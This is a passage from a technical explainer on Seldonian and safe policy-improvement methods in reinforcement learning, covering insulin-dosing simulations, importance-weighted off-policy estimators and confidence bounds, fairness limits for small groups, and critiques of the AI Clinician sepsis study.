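The best-known test of a Seldonian algorithm in reinforcement learning concerns insulin for type 1 diabetes. Before a meal, a patient injects

(blood sugar − target)/CF + carbohydrates/CR

where CF and CR are settings that differ between patients. If CR is too low, the formula gives too much insulin, and blood sugar can fall dangerously. Thomas and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could improve these settings for one patient without making low blood sugar more severe or more common.

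The experiment used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials of diabetes treatments. A hypothetical doctor specified a range for each of two treatment settings, and the simulated patient used a random pair of values from those ranges each day. The values had to vary because records of a single pair would have given little information about any other. The algorithm then considered 27 new policies, each of which drew the pair from a smaller region covering a quarter of the original area.

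The algorithm had only 27 candidate regions, so it could test each one on all its records instead of splitting them. It divided δ = 0.05 by 28 to cover the 27 candidates and the estimate for the current policy. It applied importance weights to the records and used t-tests, which make the algorithm quasi-Seldonian. Among the regions that passed, it chose the one with the best predicted control of blood sugar.

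Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials and compared the results with those of a similar algorithm that had no safety test. The algorithm without the test always changed the settings, and with little data it often made low blood sugar worse, even though its reward penalized lows. The algorithm with the test never made low blood sugar worse. It sometimes found a new policy after a month of data, often from about 75 days, and always after about five months.

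The delay was short because the untested algorithm also needed about 75 days before 95% of its changes were safe. Both algorithms had to stay within the doctor's ranges, which included settings that caused frequent lows, so the ranges don't explain the difference between the two algorithms.

However, both algorithms increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, which the limit didn't cover. In 32 further trials, the researchers limited high blood sugar instead, and the algorithm obeyed that limit too. The algorithm needed more data when the researchers replaced the graded score for low blood sugar with the share of the day below a threshold. That measure is zero for most of the day, so each record provides less information.

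The algorithm had no failures in 200 trials, which is strong evidence that its failure probability was within the 5% limit for this simulated patient. The trials can't show that the simulator matches real bodies, and Thomas and colleagues warn against using the algorithm directly in treatment.

### Improving on a baseline in several ways at once

The insulin test is an example of safe policy improvement, which means finding a better policy while guaranteeing, with high probability, that it is no worse than the baseline. Early methods protected only the main reward. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, protect each objective separately. For d objectives, they require

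Pr( J_k(π) − J_k(baseline) > −ζ for every k ) > 1 − δ

where J_k is the expected return on objective k and ζ is a small permitted loss. The user still chooses weights that say which objectives matter most, but a mistake in the weights can't justify making one objective much worse.

They study two ways to meet this requirement. One uses held-out records and importance weights to put a lower bound on each return, with δ/d for each objective. The other, an extension of a method called SPIBB, limits changes wherever the records are thin. In every state x, it requires

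Σ e(x, a) · |π(a | x) − π_b(a | x)| ≤ ε

Here π_b is the baseline and e(x, a) is the margin of error for action a in state x. Suppose ε is 0.1, and a doctor has used one treatment often (e = 0.1) and another rarely (e = 0.5). The new policy can shift at most 17% of the probability from the common treatment to the rare one. If both margins were 0.05, the policy could shift all of the probability. In a model fitted to the records, the policy must also do at least as well as the baseline on every objective.

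Satija and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss on any objective is at most ε·v_max/(1 − γ), where v_max is the highest possible value. One of their experiments uses γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, which makes this bound ten times v_max. No policy could lose that much, so the theorem guarantees nothing at these settings, and the evidence that the method is safe comes from the experiments.

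In one experiment, a program had to cross 100 randomly generated grids without spending too long in pits. With δ = 0.1, both methods failed less than 10% of the time for every amount of data, except that the SPIBB version exceeded 10% when ε was as high as 1. A program that maximised only the weighted sum of the objectives often did worse than the baseline on one of them, even with more data.

They also used records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis. One objective was survival, and the other was to avoid treatments that doctors had given fewer than ten times in the same situation. These are some of the estimated results:

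| Policy | Survival score (higher is better) | Rare-treatment score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 64.78 | 13.58 |
| Survival only, no limits | 97.68 | 27.64 |
| Survival only, SPIBB limits | 66.11 | 13.42 |
| Equal weights, no limits | 87.17 | 2.41 |
| Equal weights, SPIBB limits | 86.77 | 2.53 |

The unrestricted survival policy looks best, but its score would mean almost nobody died. The policy recommended drugs that raise blood pressure in 562 of the 722 situations where doctors usually gave none, often in large doses. The SPIBB policy with equal weights did so in 93. Satija and colleagues say that these results are only estimates from records and that the policies aren't ready for patients.

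The table also shows that a search with a guarantee can still miss a much better policy. The last policy meets both limits and has a much higher survival score than the third, although the third was supposed to maximise survival within the same limits. With equal weights, the program without limits did just as well, which Satija and colleagues describe as a rare case.

An organisation that updates its policy repeatedly must also choose a baseline for comparison. *TAME* (2026), a study of systems that improve themselves in a loop, shows that losses can accumulate if the organisation compares each new policy only with the previous one. If the test allows each update to raise the default rate by half a percentage point, ten updates could raise it by five points. Comparing every version with the original baseline prevents this.

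### Working with unfamiliar partners

A policy that was safe with one set of teammates may be dangerous with another. For example, a fast warehouse robot may work well beside cautious robots but crash into reckless ones. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) extends the safety test to teams whose members haven't trained together.

The algorithm starts with a list of candidate policies, records of earlier teamwork and a list of ways the teammates might behave. It uses some of the records to work out which kind of teammate it faces and how the environment responds. From this, it predicts each candidate's results, then corrects those predictions with the remaining records. It divides δ by the number of candidates and returns the most rewarding candidate that passes.

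The new algorithm was tested on three games. In the simplest, three players advance only if they all choose the same action, and the limit concerned how often they agree. Choosing the candidate policy with the best estimated reward, without a test, led to an unacceptable choice in 10–25% of runs, but the new algorithm never returned an unacceptable policy. In a two-player version of blackjack, it needed about 5,000 recorded games before it started returning policies. With the t-test and very few records, it occasionally returned an unacceptable policy. A stricter bound prevented this, but the algorithm then returned policies less often. In a larger game about gathering food, the t-test version returned a policy in about 75% of runs with 10,000 records.

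The method assumes that teammates will behave as they did in the records, whatever the new policy does. This may be true of robots with fixed programs, but people may change their behavior. For instance, warehouse workers might learn that a new robot always gives way and start stepping in front of it.

### When the algorithm finds no solution

In the same experiments, Zorzi and colleagues replaced their estimation method with an older one that ignores what is known about teammates. This version also never chose a bad policy in the simplest game, mainly because it rarely chose any policy. In blackjack, it returned no policy, even with 10,000 records.

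A failure rate of zero does not by itself show that an algorithm is useful. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm that always returns "no solution found" satisfies the guarantee for any δ, though they expect it to score poorly on the designer's measure of performance. RobinHood's second theorem rules out such an algorithm in the long run, but a user with a fixed number of records also needs to know how often the algorithm returns a policy. The classification and insulin experiments report this rate alongside the failure rate, so the algorithms can be compared fairly.

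Thomas and colleagues define g so that "no solution found" always counts as acceptable. That makes sense if the organisation then goes back to a policy that is itself acceptable. But suppose a lender's current rule refuses group B 20 percentage points more often than group A, and the limit is 10 points. If the algorithm finds no solution, the lender keeps using the current rule. The guarantee still holds, even though new applicants in group B face a gap twice as large as the limit.

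This affects small groups most. The lender in the first row of the earlier table rejects a candidate with a measured gap of 2 points because it has only 100 records for group B. If its current rule has the 20-point gap, rejecting the candidate leaves that gap in place for group B, the group the test was meant to protect. The lender still needs the test, because with so few records the candidate's true gap might be above 10 points. It could collect more records about B or accept a larger δ, but it should make that choice openly and in advance.

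One of RobinHood's reviewers asked why the algorithm returns nothing instead of a policy that chooses at random with equal probabilities, which would treat groups alike. Such a policy would satisfy a limit on approval rates, though a lender that approved half of all applicants at random would make many bad loans. For a limit on harm it could be disastrous, since random insulin doses would be much worse than the doctor's settings. Thomas and colleagues concede that their approach may be unusable when a decision has to be made and there is no existing policy to fall back on.

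## Estimating harm from records of past decisions

A lender can learn how many people a new policy would refuse by running it on old applications. It can't learn the default rate that way, because the defaults in its records are on loans made under the old policy. ELF and the insulin algorithm dealt with this problem by giving more weight to records of actions that the new policy is more likely to take.

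### Weighting one decision

Suppose a lender assigned 1,000 borrowers at random to monthly or weekly repayments, and is now considering a policy that would use the weekly plan more often:

| Plan | Borrowers | Defaults | Old chance | New chance | Weight | Weighted defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 800 | 40 | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 20 |
| Weekly | 200 | 4 | 20% | 60% | 3 | 12 |

The importance weight is the probability of the logged action under the new policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. The weighted defaults add up to 32, so the estimated default rate is 3.2%. This matches the expected rate for a policy that puts 40% of borrowers on a plan with a 5% default rate and 60% on a plan with a 2% default rate.

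The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many possible sets of records equals the true rate. To see why, take an applicant x, and write b(a | x) for the behaviour policy's probability of action a and h(x, a) for the average harm that follows. The behaviour policy's probability cancels:

Σ b(a | x) × [π(a | x) / b(a | x)] × h(x, a) = Σ π(a | x) × h(x, a)

The right side is the average harm under the new policy. The cancellation requires overlap, meaning b is above zero for every action π might take. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this requirement is fairly modest. Evaluating one policy requires records only along the path that policy would follow, whereas finding the best policy requires records along the best policy's path.

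### Ten decisions in a row

The probability of a whole history is a product of the chance of each action and the chance of what followed it. Borrowers respond to a given action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so their part of the product cancels too. Only the action probabilities remain:

w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_T | s_T) / b(a_T | s_T)]

Averaging w × harm over the recorded histories gives an unbiased estimate of harm under the new policy, without requiring a model of how borrowers behave. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

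An unbiased estimate can still be useless. Suppose that each month for ten months, a program tossed a coin to decide whether to send a borrower a reminder, and the lender wants to know what the default rate would be if it always sent one. On average, only 1 history in 1,024 contains ten reminders. Each such history gets a weight of 1,024, and all the others get zero. With 1,000 histories, there is a 38% chance that none has ten reminders.

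If 5% of borrowers would default under the new policy, the estimate is 0% about 95% of the time and 102% or more the rest of the time. The estimates average 5%, but no single set of records gives an estimate close to that.

The two policies needn't differ so starkly for this to happen. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulates a programme that decides in each period whether to pay a family an extra home visit. Both policies sometimes visit and sometimes don't, but the variance of the weights still multiplies by about 1.43 with every step:

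| Steps | Variance of whole-history weights | Variance of state-frequency weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 14.4 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 256 | 1.27 |
| 32 | 73,000 | 2.92 |
| 64 | 5.8 billion | 6.28 |

As a rule of thumb, n weighted histories give an estimate about as precise as n/(1 + variance of the weights) direct observations of the new policy would. If the variance is 14.4, a thousand eight-step histories are equivalent to about 65 direct observations.

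Variance estimated from the records may be too low. When Rawat estimated it from 100,000 simulated histories, the figure for 64 steps was lower than the figure for 32, because the histories with enormous weights were too rare to appear. A lender who calculates a margin of error from such a sample will be far too confident.

### What each refinement gives up

**Per-decision weights** use only the actions taken before each outcome. For a payment missed in the third month, a history needs to match only in the first three months, so about 125 of the 1,000 histories count, each with a weight of 8. This keeps the estimate unbiased and usually reduces its variance, but it doesn't help with a harm that the lender measures only at the end.

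**Self-normalised weighting** divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of histories, so the estimated default rate can't exceed 100%. In the reminder example, the estimate is the default rate among matching histories, and there is no estimate if none match. In a ten-step simulation by Rawat, 21 of 40 sets of records gave no estimate for this reason. The method is also biased in small samples. If only one record has a non-zero weight, the weight cancels and the estimate is just the outcome recorded under the old policy.

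**Doubly robust estimates** start from a model's prediction and use the weighted records to correct it:

estimate = average of [ ĥ(x, π) + w × (h − ĥ(x, a)) ]

Here ĥ(x, a) is the predicted harm from the recorded action, ĥ(x, π) is the predicted harm under the new policy, and h is the harm that actually occurred. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that 4% of borrowers will default on either repayment plan. Per 1,000 borrowers, it predicts 8 too few defaults on the monthly plan and 4 too many on the weekly plan. Weighting these errors gives a correction of 8 × 0.5 − 4 × 3 = −8 defaults per 1,000 borrowers, which lowers the estimate from 4% to the correct 3.2%. If the model had correctly predicted 5% and 2%, its errors would have averaged zero, so wrong weights would not have caused bias. The estimate is therefore right on average if either the model or the weights are right.

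A simpler version replaces the model with a constant baseline. The lender subtracts it from every outcome before weighting and adds it back afterwards. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that ordinary, self-normalised and doubly robust estimates are all baseline corrections of this kind, and gives a formula for the baseline that minimises the estimate's variance.

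**State-frequency weights** avoid the long product. Suppose borrowers are either up to date or behind. If they always got reminders, 60% would be up to date in month ten, compared with 40% in the records. A month-ten record of an up-to-date borrower who got a reminder then has a weight of (0.6/0.4) × 2 = 3 instead of 1,024. The lender estimates the 60% by starting from the first month and using weighted records to predict each month's mix of borrowers from the previous month's. This assumes that the recorded state includes everything in the past that affects the future. If borrowers start ignoring reminders after the ninth one, but the state records only whether they are up to date, the estimate is wrong however many records there are.

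Rawat compared seven estimators on the home-visit problem, repeating each test 500 times. The errors below are root mean squared errors:

| Estimator | Error, 2,000 histories of 16 steps | Error relative to true value, 500 histories of 64 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.11 | 3% |
| State-frequency weights | 0.21 | 13% |
| Doubly robust, self-normalised | 0.34 | 21% |
| Doubly robust | 0.37 | 124% |
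| Self-normalised weights | 0.46 | 29% |
| Per-decision weights | 0.60 | 206% |
| Whole-history weights | 1.56 | 285% |

The model did best partly because it had the right form, with five states and two actions. In a separate test with 500 histories of 16 steps, a deliberately wrong model had a bias of 0.38, which more data would not have removed. Doubly robust estimates based on the wrong model had no detectable bias, but with this few records their variance was so high that their typical error was 0.78, compared with 0.41 for the wrong model alone.

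Thomas and Brunskill introduced the self-normalised doubly robust estimate in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, where they reported squared errors often orders of magnitude lower than those of existing methods. No estimator is best in every setting. For long sequences, state-frequency weights or a good model are usually among the best choices. For one or two decisions with known probabilities, a doubly robust estimate gives most of the benefit of a model without depending on it.

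Real records are often much scarcer than simulated ones. Rawat describes a trial of a phone app that sent activity suggestions at random, up to five times a day for 42 days. The researchers used state-frequency weights on the records of 37 adults to compare policies that nobody had run. They estimated that sending suggestions only at home or work would raise step counts in the next half hour by about 22%, compared with sending none. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference in log step count ran from −0.016 to 0.402, which includes zero, so the records don't show that the suggestions work.

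### From an estimate to a bound

The safety test needs an upper bound on harm as well as an estimate. If weighted outcomes lie between 0 and b, the Hoeffding margin given earlier becomes b times as wide.

The empirical Bernstein inequality also uses V, the variance observed in the sample. Its margin is

√( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The range b now appears only in the second term, which shrinks in proportion to n instead of its square root.

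For an upper bound on harm, it is safer to apply the weights to people who were not harmed. The lender finds a lower bound L on the weighted rate of non-default, and concludes that the default rate is at most 1 − L. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022) call this the "mirroring trick" in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*. If the records lack some action that the new policy would take, the weighted rate of non-default is too low, so the bound on defaults is cautiously high. If the lender applied the weights to defaults instead, the missing action would make the estimated default rate too low.

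For the 1,000 borrowers on repayment plans, with δ = 0.05 and an estimate of 3.2%, the upper bounds on the default rate are:

| Method | Weighted non-defaults | The same, with a baseline of 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 14.5% | 7.6% |
| Student's t | 8.5% | 4.3% |

The baseline removes most of the variance, because nearly everyone repays and the weights would otherwise turn these identical outcomes into very different numbers. It doesn't tighten the bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores variance. With a limit of 5%, the new policy would pass only under the t-test with a baseline.

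Here the largest weight is 3. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, examined what happens when weights can be huge. They used 100,000 histories of a standard test problem in which a weak car must rock its way up a hill. Each history had 20 steps, and the scale for returns ran from 0 to 1. The largest weighted return they observed was about 316, but the largest possible one was more than a billion. The average was 0.191, and the 95% lower bounds were:

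| Method | Lower bound on the return |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Capped empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |

The first two bounds are negative, so they are uninformative because returns can't be negative anyway. Anderson's inequality depends on the largest value in the sample instead of the largest possible one, but it requires that all the histories come from the same behaviour policy. The last method, which Thomas and colleagues introduced, replaces every weighted return above a cap c with c. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. Because a low cap reduces the average too much while a high one widens the margin between the sample average and the bound, Thomas and colleagues use a twentieth of the data to choose the cap and the rest to calculate the bound.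 In this problem the best cap was about 100.

They also tested the method on a simulator of online advertising, fitted to data from a Fortune 50 company. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per 20-step history and the new one 0.086, an improvement of about 12%. It took 2 million histories to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better, and the lower bound on its clicks per history was still only 0.077. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22. A website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day can collect that many histories, but few hospitals or small lenders could.

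Rawat describes bounds from 2024 that compress large weights with a logarithm instead of cutting them off. These bounds also hold when an organisation uses them to choose among policies.

### Approximate bounds and the direction of error

Student's t-test and the bootstrap need far less data. The bootstrap draws thousands of new samples from the records, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages as the margin of error. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) compared both methods with the capped bound on a distribution with a long upper tail. Each method had to produce lower bounds with a 5% chance of error. Over 100,000 trials with samples of 20 to 2,000, the capped bound was never wrong. The t-test was too cautious in small samples, but its error rate approached 5% in large ones. The bootstrap's error rate stayed close to 5% at all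 sample sizes.

Those results are for lower bounds. A small sample from a long-tailed distribution usually misses the rare large values, so its average is too low. This makes lower bounds conservative, but it also means that upper bounds are often too low. In the reminder example with a true default rate of 5%, about 95% of samples contain no default with a weight above zero. If the lender weights the defaults, the t-test fails as it did earlier for rare harms. Both it and the bootstrap give an upper bound of 0% for such a sample, so they are wrong about 95% of the time instead of 5%. If the lender instead weights the borrowers who did not default, the t-test is wrong only about 0.3% of the time, but it usually shows only that the default rate is at most 100%, because the records contain so little relevant information.

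A baseline brings back some of this danger. With a baseline of 1, weighting non-defaults is the same calculation as weighting defaults, so the lender gets a narrower margin but loses the protection.

Approximate confidence intervals can be accurate when the weights are moderate. In the home-visit problem with 1,000 histories of eight steps each, Rawat found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 94–95% of the time for whole-history, per-decision and doubly robust estimates.

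Recent work tries to get more from small samples by using models. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) argued that importance sampling can need impractical amounts of data in fields such as robotics. *PERRY* (2025) proposes two ways to calculate confidence intervals from a mixture of real and synthetic histories. In *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues fit a model to the records, use it to generate new sets of histories under the old policy, and recalculate the estimate for each set.

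They tested this on a problem with two states and on a grid where falling off a cliff costs 50 points. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value, and their average width, for policies that differed from the one behind the records:

| Problem and number of histories | Resampling whole histories | Model-based bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Two states, 100 | 92%, width 1.53 | 93%, width 1.36 |
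| Cliff, 50 | 93%, width 944 | 72%, width 687 |
| Cliff, 200 | 94%, width 5.56 | 88%, width 5.57 |
| Cliff, 1,000 | 94%, width 2.47 | 94%, width 2.50 |

In the two-state problem, the model gave narrower intervals without losing accuracy. On the cliff with 50 histories, 28% of its intervals missed the true value instead of 5%, probably because a model fitted to so few records leaves out events missing from those records. Resampling whole histories was more reliable there, but its intervals were too wide to be useful. For a safety test, an interval that is too wide is better than one that misses the true value, since it leads to "no solution found" instead of a harmful policy.

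### Checking the results as they arrive

An ordinary confidence interval is valid for one sample size, fixed in advance. A lender whose interval is inconclusive will be tempted to collect more records and recompute it. If the lender computes a 95% interval ten times as the data accumulate, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 19%, and this chance approaches 100% if the lender keeps checking indefinitely.

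A confidence sequence avoids this. It is a series of intervals [Lₜ, Uₜ], one for each sample size, such that

Pr(the true value lies in [Lₜ, Uₜ] for every t) ≥ 1 − δ

The lender may look after every record and stop whenever it likes. Waudby-Smith and colleagues construct such sequences from imaginary bets. To test whether the average reward could be as low as v, start with $1 and, after each record, multiply the money by

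1 + λ(wR − v)

where R is a reward between 0 and 1, w is its weight and λ is the size of the bet. With v = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, a weighted reward of 1.5 multiplies the money by 1.5, and a reward of 0 multiplies it by 0.75. If the true average is v, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. Once it does reach $20, the lender can reject v. The lower limit at any time is the smallest value it can't yet reject. For harm, the lender bets on the weighted rate of non-harm.

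*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) introduced this approach for contextual bandits, but gave no theory of how wide the intervals are. Waudby-Smith and colleagues extend it to behaviour policies that change as they learn, and prove that one version narrows almost as fast as an ordinary interval if the weighted rewards have finite variance. They also add doubly robust predictions, which in their simulations made the intervals narrower in large samples but wider in small ones. They limit the size of the predictions because the argument about fair bets no longer holds if the weighted outcomes can fall too far below zero.

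An organisation can therefore test a new policy while the old one is still running, and switch as soon as the evidence is strong enough. But the old policy must choose at random with known probabilities. The optimistic learners described earlier, such as UCB, choose a single action with certainty in each round, so their records can't be used for this test.

### One bound for each group

Fairness limits need a separate bound for each group, so each bound rests on fewer records. Suppose a lender has 10,000 histories, 5% of them from group B, and the weights have a variance of 14.4, as in the eight-step home-visit problem. By the rule of thumb, group B's 500 histories give about as much information as 32 direct observations. If the new policy harms 2% of the group, 32 observations will include fewer than one case of harm on average.

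With these weights, the 299 harm-free observations needed to show a harm rate below 1% correspond to about 4,600 histories from group B, or 92,000 in total.

Selective labels make this worse. If the old rule approved half of group A and a tenth of group B, testing a policy that approves everyone requires weighting each approval in A by 2 and each in B by 10. Group B therefore has both fewer recorded loans and larger weights.

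In an extreme example from Waudby-Smith and colleagues, a trial gives a new treatment to one patient in five, but to only one in 1,000 in a small high-risk group. Most treated patients have a weight of 5, and a few have a weight of 1,000. The paper's intervals can still be narrow for the patients as a whole because they depend on the observed variance instead of the largest possible weight. But a narrow interval for all patients is little help in drawing conclusions about the high-risk group, since 1,000 of its members supply only one treated case on average.

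*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* applies the doubly robust estimate to each group separately. Its main example is a program that chooses when to remind patients to collect prescriptions. Women in the records collected theirs more often than men, and a policy trained only to maximise collections widened the gap. The paper's method limits the estimated gap during training, but it doesn't allow for error in the estimates, so the true gap may exceed the limit, especially if one group is small.

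### When the average is the wrong quantity

A policy can improve the average result while ruining a few people. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate the whole distribution of returns instead. For any value v, they add up the weights of the histories whose return G is at most v:

F̂(v) = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × [1 if Gᵢ ≤ v, otherwise 0]

Suppose a lender has records of how five borrowers' savings changed over a year:

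| Change in savings | Weight | Estimated share with this result or worse |
|---|---|---|
| −$3,000 | 0.5 | 10% |
| −$500 | 0.5 | 20% |
| $0 | 1 | 40% |
| +$500 | 1 | 60% |
| +$1,000 | 2 | 100% |

Under the new policy, borrowers gain an estimated $150 on average, but the worst-off fifth lose an average of $1,750. Researchers call the average outcome among the worst-off conditional value at risk. The same table can be used to calculate the median, the variance or any other summary of the outcomes. A lender could limit the losses of the worst-off fifth in each group, because a limit on average savings would miss those losses.

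To turn this into a guarantee, Chandak and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds on F at several chosen values, dividing δ among them. The share of people at or below v can't fall as v rises, so these bounds also limit F between the chosen values. Together they form a band that contains the whole true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. The lender then finds the least favourable distribution that fits inside the band, and might conclude, for example, that at most 8% of borrowers lose $1,000 or more. All such conclusions hold at once, so the lender can examine as many summaries as it likes without dividing δ again.

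In tests on a diabetes simulator, a recommendation system and a navigation task, each repeated 30 times, the method's bounds on the average were often about as narrow as those from the capped method designed for averages. Its bounds on the variance often needed a tenth as much data as an earlier specialised method. A bootstrap version gave much narrower bounds but no guarantee. Bounds on the median narrowed faster than those on the variance or on the worst results, which depend on rare histories. The method still uses whole-history weights, so the data it needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

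Waudby-Smith and colleagues provide confidence bands for contextual bandits that remain valid however often the lender checks them. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) instead uses estimated quantiles to predict a range for an individual outcome under the new policy. This range is closer to what a patient wants to know, because one person's result is uncertain even when the average is known exactly.

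## When the records cannot support the test

A high-confidence bound depends on assumptions about the records. If one is false, collecting more data only narrows the interval around a wrong answer. In *Mechanizing Soundness of Off-Policy Evaluation*, Yeager, Moss and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what the basic method requires. They wrote a proof of about 10,000 lines for HOL4, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument.

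The proof establishes that the ordinary importance-weighted estimate is unbiased, and that Hoeffding's inequality turns it into a lower bound on the new policy's return that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It covers actions chosen from a list, actions on a continuous scale, and mixtures of the two. For the result to apply to real records, the user has to be right about several things:

- The behaviour policy sometimes took every action the new policy might take.
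- The user knows the behaviour policy's probabilities.
- Whoever chose the actions used only information that is in the records.
- Patients start and respond in the same way under both policies.
- The records are accurate and independent of each other, and the weighted returns stay within a known range.

The records don't have to show the patient's full condition, as long as it influenced the choice of treatment only through what they do show. HOL4 can't check any of this against a hospital's files. The proof also doesn't cover self-normalised weights, t-tests or the bootstrap, and Yeager and colleagues leave the correctness of the software to future work.

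### The AI Clinician

Much of the evidence on what happens when these assumptions fail comes from studies of sepsis, in which an infection leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, but doses vary widely from doctor to doctor. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a program that learned doses from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. Every four hours, the program assigned each patient to one of 750 states and chose one of 25 dose combinations. Survival scored 100 and death scored −100.

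They then estimated the program's results from 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, using self-normalised weights and the bootstrap. The median estimate was 56.9 for the doctors and 84.5 for the program. If a stay lasts about 14 steps, as in the Boston data, the doctors' score corresponds to a death rate of roughly 17%, close to the 16.4% of these patients who died in hospital. The program's score would correspond to a death rate below 2%.

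Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed to another suspicious result. In most of the 500 versions of the model that Komorowski and colleagues had built, a policy of giving no drugs to anyone also scored higher than the doctors. Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the program with 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. Their version recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

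Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They explain that the no-drug estimate discards every patient who received a drug, so it covers only the healthiest. They argue that the same bias does not explain the program's score, because the program recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. They also object that Jeter and colleagues used a different model and far fewer patients, and that one patient proves little. These objections are reasonable, but by explaining the no-drug estimate this way, they concede that this method of evaluation can give a high score to a policy that no doctor would accept.

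### Actions missing from the records

A small example shows how the no-drug policy could score so well. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill and 400 are severely ill. Doctors give drugs to half of the mildly ill and all of the severely ill. The death rate for the mildly ill is 10% with or without drugs. For the severely ill, it is 40% with drugs and would be 60% without them. The overall death rate is therefore 22% now and would be 30% if nobody got drugs.

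Only 300 records match the no-drug policy, all of them from mildly ill patients. Each has a weight of 2, so the weights add up to 600, and the 30 deaths among them count as 60. The self-normalised estimate of the death rate is therefore 60/600, or 10%, which is less than half the current rate, even though the policy would raise that rate by 8 points.

The hospital can detect this failure from the average weight. With overlap, the weights average about 1. Here they average 0.6, because the records have no evidence of how the other 40% of patients would fare without drugs. Self-normalising hides the shortfall by dividing by the total weight, 600, instead of the number of patients, 1,000. If the hospital assumes nothing about those 400 patients, the death rate without drugs could be anywhere from 6% to 46%. In long histories the average weight can also be low by chance, so it is safer to check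 overlap separately for each state and action.

As a precaution, Komorowski and colleagues left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They report that doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, doctors had taken it 5% of the time or less. An action with a 5% probability gets a weight of about 20, and two in a row get a combined weight of about 400.

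They also evaluated a slightly random version of their policy, which follows the recommendation 99% of the time, so that a single disagreement wouldn't reduce a history's weight to zero. This makes little practical difference because, if doctors were equally likely to take either action, a history with one disagreement would get about 1/2,400 of the weight of a history with none.

With so few useful histories, the conclusion can depend on the estimator. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained a similar program on records of 19,275 sepsis patients. They split the data at random 50 times, using 80% to learn a policy and 20% to evaluate it:

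| Estimator | Result for the learned policy |
|---|---|
| Per-decision weights; doubly robust | Estimates varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range of −100 to 100 |
| Model alone | So optimistic that it implied no deaths and much shorter stays |
| Doubly robust, self-normalised | The policy seemed better than the doctors |
| Per-decision weights, self-normalised | The apparent advantage disappeared |

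Each evaluation used 3,855 patients. According to *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), these gave only as much information as a few dozen patients treated under the new policy would have.

Newer estimators don't necessarily fix this. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes tests in two sepsis simulators, where researchers could run the new policy to find its true value. In one simulator, the true value was 0.833, but the median estimate from a method based on state-frequency weights was 0.206. In the other, the same method's median estimate was 0.199 too high. Agreement between estimators is only limited reassurance because they may share the same false assumptions, as Zhao (2026) points out in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*.

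The simplest remedy for poor overlap is to consider only policies close to what doctors already do. According to the 2019 guidelines, such records are most reliable for refining existing practice, not for discovering new treatments. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) describes a program that labels actions as accepted, rejected or unobserved, so a doctor can see where evidence is lacking.

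If a new policy includes a treatment that nobody has used, the treatment has to be tried before the policy can be evaluated. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) proposes a short trial. In its sepsis simulator, the old policy used antibiotics and ventilation, alone or together, and the new one could also use vasopressors. The method combines 500 short runs of the new policy with 5,000 complete histories from the old one. The short runs show the new policy's early effects, and the old histories help predict later outcomes from those effects. This saves time, but some patients still have to receive the untested treatment.

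### Guessing the doctors' probabilities

A program can log the probability of each action it takes, but doctors don't record these probabilities, so researchers have to fit a model of how likely a doctor was to choose each treatment. Small errors in the model multiply over a long history. If every fitted probability is 10% too low, the importance weight after 13 decisions is about four times too large.

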